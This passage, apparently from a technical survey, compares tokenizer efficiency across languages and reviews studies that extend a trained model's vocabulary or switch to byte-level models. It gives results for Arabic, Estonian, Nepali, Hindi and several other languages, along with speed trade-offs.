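Altıntaş and Raffel counted tokens for the same sentences with tokenizers of about 120,000 to 128,000 entries. The figures are relative to the number Llama 3's tokenizer needs for the English sentences:

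| Language | Llama 3 | BPE trained on the 21 languages | MoTo | Parity-aware BPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.31 |
| Indonesian | 1.55 | 1.06 | 1.15 | 1.32 |
| Chinese | 1.29 | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.24 |
| Greek | 2.26 | 1.48 | 1.57 | 1.38 |

English needs 31% more tokens with parity-aware BPE than with Llama 3's tokenizer. Compared with ordinary BPE trained on the same languages, parity-aware BPE uses about 7% fewer tokens for Greek but 25% more for Indonesian, because Indonesian was among the languages that needed the fewest tokens before. MoTo with 16,000 entries per language lowers the figure for English to 1.10 and for Indonesian to 1.03, but it needs about 245,000 entries in total.

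The extra tokens didn't make these models measurably worse at English overall. Across seven English tests, MoTo averaged 0.5 points higher than Llama 3's tokenizer, and parity-aware BPE averaged 0.4 points higher, with a standard error of about 0.4. Lee and colleagues did find statistically significant losses with parity-aware BPE, of 1.2 points on sentence completion and 2.2 points on science questions. English scores were 0.7 points higher with the Latent Core Tokenizer than with ordinary BPE.

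## Adding vocabulary to a trained model, or reading bytes

If missing vocabulary entries lower a model's accuracy in a language, adding them to the trained model should raise it. But the new entries have to be trained on extra text, which would probably improve the model even with its old vocabulary. A fair test compares the model with a second one trained on the same text without the new entries. In most such tests, the new entries reduced the number of tokens needed to encode text but did little for accuracy, and in some they lowered it. A more radical alternative is to drop the learned vocabulary and have the model read bytes.

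### How developers extend a vocabulary

A developer chooses the new entries, gives each one a starting vector, and then trains the model on text in the language.

Many developers choose new entries by training a separate tokenizer on the language and appending whatever the old vocabulary lacks. The extended tokenizer can never produce some of these entries. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (Purason, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tokenizer that splits "information" into "inform" and "ation". Adding "infor" and "mation" changes nothing, because the tokenizer still applies its old merges first. The researchers added 32,000 entries this way to Qwen2.5's tokenizer for each of 70 languages. On average, merges could never produce 10.5% of the added entries, and 20.9% did not occur in 10,000 documents. When the researchers instead continued byte-pair encoding (BPE) from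 where the old tokenizer had stopped, merges could produce every entry and only 7.0% went unused. The usual method needed 9.6% more tokens than continued BPE for the same text.

The most common starting vector is the average of the vectors of the pieces that the new entry replaces:

new vector = (vector of piece 1 + … + vector of piece *n*) ÷ *n*

Suppose a model splits the Swahili *watu* (people) into "wa" and "tu", whose vectors are (0.2, 0.6) and (0.4, 0.0). The new entry "watu" starts at their average, (0.3, 0.3). This is only a rough guess at the word's meaning, since the average ignores the order of the pieces.

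A newer method takes a new entry's starting vector from inside the model. When a model reads a word in several pieces, it often combines them into a representation of the whole word in its early layers. *Defragmenting Language Models* gives the example of "Layla", which the tokenizer splits into "L", "ay" and "la". The model had assembled "Lay" by the first layer and the full name by the fifth. To check for this, researchers copy the internal vector at one of the pieces into a prompt designed to make the model repeat a word. If the model writes "Layla", it has assembled the name, and they convert the internal vector into a starting vector for the new entry.

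Adding vocabulary to a trained model often improves accuracy only a little. One reason may be that the model already assembles common words from their pieces, so a separate entry for such a word saves tokens but gives the model little new information. In a language the model barely knows, it may not assemble the words, but it also has little knowledge from which to build a good starting vector for a new entry.

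### Arabic and Estonian with the same extra text

AlOtaibi, Alyahya and colleagues (2025), in *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes*, trained Llama 3.2 1B further on Arabic, once with its own tokenizer and once with a replacement of the same size (128,000 entries). They built the replacement from text with the same mix of sources as the new training text. These are the scores on four Arabic tests, in per cent:

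| Test | No extra training | Extra training, old vocabulary | Extra training, new vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACVA (true-or-false questions on culture) | 60 | 70 | 72 |
| Culture-Arabic-MMLU (four choices) | 23 | 24 | 27 |
| Arabic-Exam (four choices) | 24 | 26 | 27 |
| Alghafa (two to five choices) | 31 | 32 | 32 |

On ACVA, the extra text raised the score by 10 points and the new vocabulary by another 2. Without the middle column, all 12 points would seem to come from the new vocabulary. On Culture-Arabic-MMLU, the new vocabulary added 3 points, more than the text did, but both models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing.

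Which new tokenizer was used mattered about as much as replacing the old one. With a tokenizer whose Arabic training text came only from Wikipedia, the model scored 75% on ACVA but 25% on Arabic-Exam, a point lower than with the old vocabulary. AlOtaibi and colleagues also compared new vocabularies of 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 entries. The largest lowered tokens per Arabic word from 1.37 to 1.10, but accuracy did not rise consistently with vocabulary size.

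Purason and colleagues ran a similar test on Estonian, with 24 billion characters of text, half of it English. They kept the vocabulary the same size by removing 16,000 entries that Estonian and English rarely use and adding 16,000 Estonian ones. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B after the extra training:

| Estonian test | Old vocabulary | New vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (Belebele) | 52.9 | 48.7 |
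| Resolving ambiguous references (Winogrande) | 65.1 | 63.1 |
| Topic classification (SIB-200) | 80.9 | 78.4 |
| Cause and effect (XCOPA) | 70.4 | 71.8 |
| Translation from English (COMET, a quality score) | 0.835 | 0.822 |

Most of these differences are within the margin of error, and the 1B model scored about the same with either vocabulary. But the new vocabulary encoded Estonian text in about 41% fewer tokens and cut training time on the whole mix by 26%.

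### Where new entries lowered accuracy

Nepali provides a stricter test, because the researchers registered their main hypothesis in advance and measured prediction in bits per byte (BPB), which allows for the change of tokenizer. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) compares models trained on the same gigabyte of Nepali and gigabyte of English. Lower figures are better:

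| | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen model |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 0.766 | 0.852 |
| Extra training, old vocabulary | 0.471 | 0.501 |
| Extra training, standard extension | 0.483 | 0.561 |

Training on the text greatly improved both models, and both did best with their old vocabularies. The researchers also tried a version of vocabulary extension that repairs the rule for splitting text before the merges, because the original rule can block useful Nepali entries. In the main comparison, this version did slightly worse than standard extension on Qwen. With the same number of training steps, it did slightly better on Qwen and slightly worse on Llama. The old vocabulary still led by 0.049 on Qwen and 0.024 on Llama.

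With very little text, the harm can be much larger. Yamaguchi, Villavicencio and Aletras (2024), in *How Can We Effectively Expand the Vocabulary of LLMs*, trained Llama 2 on 30,000 sentences in each of ten languages, about 10 megabytes per language. They added only 100 entries per language and tried five kinds of starting vector. The table gives scores for translation from English on chrF, which here runs from 0 to 1, for six of the languages:

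| Language | No extra training | Extra training, old vocabulary | Extra training, new entries (range of five methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Burmese | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Hindi | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09–0.13 |
| Thai | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.06–0.09 |
| Japanese | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.18–0.20 |
| Swahili | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.12–0.18 |

In Arabic, adding 100 entries cancelled all the benefit from the extra text. The old vocabulary also beat all five methods in Greek and Telugu, bringing the total to six of the ten languages. Adding entries did help in Japanese, even with this little text, and in German. The gains don't track how heavily the tokenizer splits a language, since Llama 2 splits Burmese and Telugu very heavily and neither benefited.

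Yamaguchi and colleagues then changed how they trained the models. They updated only the two lowest and two highest layers, made the model predict two tokens at a time, and cut the text into shorter sequences, which allowed more updates from the same sentences. With these changes, the extended models became competitive with models that kept the old vocabulary and generated text faster, so part of the harm had come from the training method.

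Too little training on the new entries is a likely cause of the rest, as it may have been in the experiment with extra Tamil entries. Soegeng, Qorib and colleagues point out in *Parameter-Efficient Vocabulary Expansion via Cross-Lingual Embedding Alignment* (2026) that new entries get fewer training steps than the original ones. Their method, MATE, improves the representations of new entries by using words with the same meaning in the model's main language. It adds an eighth as many parameters per entry, and they report improvements on several benchmarks.

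### A larger extension for phones and laptops

Companies can afford far more training. Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, describe how Liquid AI enlarged the vocabulary of a model for phones and laptops from about 65,000 entries to 128,000. They first trained only the new vectors, on 600 billion tokens, and then the whole model on another 400 billion. The table shows scores on Global-MMLU, where guessing gives 25%:

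| Language | Old vocabulary | New entries, untrained | New vectors trained | Whole model trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 32.0 | 26.2 | 33.8 | 39.6 |
| Vietnamese | 35.8 | 25.6 | 38.8 | 47.4 |
| Indonesian | 41.9 | 34.0 | 40.2 | 51.0 |
| Malay | 38.6 | 32.8 | 37.5 | 45.4 |
| Arabic | 51.4 | 32.9 | 50.1 | 53.2 |
| Spanish | 57.5 | 53.8 | 56.6 | 57.2 |

The first four languages had few entries in the old vocabulary and gained 7 to 12 points, while the two that it already served well hardly changed. The gains could come from the new entries or from the training text, which also contained more of the first four languages. Smith and colleagues did not train a model on the same text with the old vocabulary, so the result can't separate the two causes. The third column of scores gives a hint, because training the new vectors with the rest of the model frozen brought the four languages only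 to between 1.7 points below and 3.0 points above where they had started. Most of the gain came when the whole model could learn from the text.

Two failed variants show how easily an extension can damage abilities the model already has. In one, the researchers let both the old and new vectors change during the first stage. The score on a programming test fell to 1.8%, compared with 43.9% when only the new vectors changed, and the model began to repeat itself. In the other, they used mostly English text in the second stage. The score on English mathematics problems was 27.0%, compared with 61.8% for the balanced mix. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, stayed level or rose in both cases, so a developer who checked an extended model only with such questions could miss the damage.

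### Other extensions without a clean control

*Beyond Initialization Loss* (2026) reports results for a model with added Hindi vocabulary, trained further on roughly 50 billion tokens, half Hindi and half English. On a Hindi exam, it scored 63.77%, compared with 63.56% for the reference model without the added vocabulary. In English, it scored 74.38%, compared with 74.79%. The reference model may not have had the same extra training, in which case the new vocabulary and training text together added only 0.2 points in Hindi.

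*PLLuM* (2025), on a family of Polish models, describes a less successful case. Its developers enlarged Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary from 128,000 to 154,000 entries, so that Polish text took fewer tokens, with very little effect on English. The two models with the larger vocabulary then scored lower than models that kept the old one and trained on the full Polish corpus. The names of the two models end in "1B" and "10B", which suggests that they trained on less text, so the larger vocabulary may not explain their lower scores. An earlier study had found that about 10,000 new entries and 200 million tokens were enough to close the gap with English, though it warned that results depend on the language and the model.

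*Defragmenting Language Models* covers more languages, with 14 in Latin and other scripts. The researchers used only 1,000 or 10,000 texts per language to choose the entries, as many again for tuning, and trained nothing but the vectors. They therefore looked for fewer tokens at little cost in accuracy, and the outcome depended on the kind of language:

- Hindi and Persian, which have plenty of digital text, needed fewer tokens and kept largely stable scores.
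- Low-resource languages in other non-Latin scripts, such as Odia and Burmese, saved the most tokens but lost some accuracy.
- Low-resource languages in Latin script, such as Scottish Gaelic and Southern Sotho, saved few tokens and often lost more.

The way the researchers chose the entries also affected the results. When they picked frequent strings, as BPE does, performance fell by more than 60% in some languages with the larger set of texts. Picking words that the model already assembled internally gave a better balance of accuracy and token savings. Their own method, FragMend, also adds word parts, which saved even more tokens. An early version also added very short pieces, and leaving out those with fewer than three characters raised reading-comprehension scores from 49.0% to 62.5% in Odia and from 55.0% to 68.2% in Gujarati.

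A newer method, which takes the starting vectors for new tokens from inside the model, beat plain averages by about 20 points in several languages with non-Latin scripts. Plain averages worked best for Latin-script languages, and the newer method did poorly in languages that the model's developers don't officially support, such as Amharic and Māori, where the model has learned least.

Developers can avoid extending the vocabulary later by planning for more languages at the start, as Google did for Indian languages with MuRIL. Abagyan and colleagues (2025), in *One Tokenizer To Rule Them All*, build the tokenizer for more languages than the model first trains on. The extra entries don't help until developers train the model on text in those languages, but they can then add that text without changing the vocabulary.

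### Why bytes are not equal either

A model that reads bytes needs entries for only 256 values and a few special markers, so it can read any text, and no language can crowd another out of the vocabulary. But the number of bytes per character was fixed long before language models existed. Van der Goot explains that UTF-8 reserves its single-byte codes for basic Latin letters, digits and control characters to stay compatible with ASCII, an older standard. Scripts added to Unicode later tend to need three or four bytes per character.

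ByT5, a model that Google researchers published in 2022, reads these bytes directly. Its token premiums are therefore the same as the byte premiums. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* lists premiums of 3.51 for Burmese, 3.64 for Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, and 3.94 for Shan, from the work of Petrov and colleagues. (The 5.10 that Arnett, Chang and Bergen found for Burmese is higher, so the figure depends on how researchers measure it.)

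These ratios are much lower than the 11.70 for Burmese and 15.05 for Shan with GPT-4's tokenizer, but that doesn't mean Burmese text gets shorter. Take an English text of 100 tokens, at an assumed 4.5 bytes per token:

| Language | Tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 450 |
| Burmese | 1,170 | 1,580 |
| Shan | 1,505 | 1,773 |

All three sequences get longer when the model reads bytes, but their length ratios to English fall because the English sequence grows by the largest factor. A Burmese speaker would wait longer for an answer than with a model that reads tokens, unless the model processed each byte much faster than a token.

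A different encoding could reduce the inequality before text reaches a model. Van der Goot sketches one in which the first byte identifies the script and the following bytes identify the character. Of Unicode's 175 scripts, 150 would need one further byte per character, 24 would need two, and only Chinese characters would need three. If the script byte appeared only when the script changed, most alphabets would take about one byte per letter. In a separate test, van der Goot gave the shortest codes to the most frequent characters in a sample of 1,742 combinations of language and script. This reduced the total size by about 10%, but frequency again decides which characters get the short codes.

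### Models that group bytes

Other researchers keep UTF-8 and shorten the sequence afterwards. MYTE does this with short codes for word parts, but it requires a list of word parts prepared in advance. MAGNET (2024), by Ahia and colleagues, needs no such list. It reads bytes, and a small component predicts where each group of bytes should end. The model then pools the vectors within each group and processes the groups instead of single bytes. Each script has its own predictor, so the model can learn longer groups for a script with three-byte letters than for Latin. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* describes the resulting segmentation as more equitable across languages.

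The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) also groups bytes, but it uses a single predictor for all languages. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, this left Southeast Asian languages with far more groups than English. MAGNET addresses this weakness with separate predictors for each script, although a predictor for a script with little text may also learn poorly. Inflection AI's *One Brain, Many Tongues* presents a multilingual BLT that adds only 4% new parameters, so adding languages to a byte model would take less compute than training one from scratch.

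Grouping bytes more equally across languages has not generally improved accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, MYTE beat BPE only at inference and translation, and BLT did not beat BPE on any test, though the results may differ for larger models.

### Accuracy, speed and the amount of text

No study has directly compared vocabulary extension with byte models on the same languages and text, but each has been compared with ordinary BPE, and neither reliably raises accuracy. Extension has the advantage of starting from what the model has already learned, whereas the byte models in Lee and colleagues' comparison had to learn all their languages from scratch.

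The two approaches differ most in speed. Smith and colleagues estimate the effect of a larger vocabulary on writing speed with this formula:

speed-up = (characters per token, new ÷ old) × (tokens per second, new ÷ old)

On a laptop processor, the larger vocabulary cut the number of tokens generated per second by 8.6%, because the model has to score every entry. A Hindi token covered 2.38 times as many characters as before, so the model generated Hindi text 2.38 × 0.914, or about 2.2, times as fast. It generated Thai 3.7 times as fast. English tokens hardly changed in length, so English slowed down by about 8%. A vocabulary of 256,000 entries would have cut a phone's speed by 37%, and a language would then have needed tokens 1.59 times as long to keep its text as fast as before. The slowdown is very small for large models in data centres, since the vocabulary makes up a small part of their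 parameters.

Byte models don't have to score every entry in a large vocabulary, but they process longer sequences or use computing time to group bytes. BLT and MYTE both took more than twice as long to train as BPE in Lee and colleagues' comparison.

How much text an extension needs depends on how many entries it adds and how the developer trains them. Yamaguchi and colleagues needed a special training method to make 100 new entries work with 10 megabytes of text. Earlier Tamil and Chinese versions of Llama used 12 and 20 gigabytes, and Liquid AI trained on a trillion tokens in many languages. In the Nepali experiment, even a gigabyte was too little for the new entries to match the old vocabulary. A byte model has no rare entries to learn, because every byte value in a script recurs constantly. It still has to learn which byte sequences form words and what those words mean, and a language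 like Lao has just as little text for learning this.
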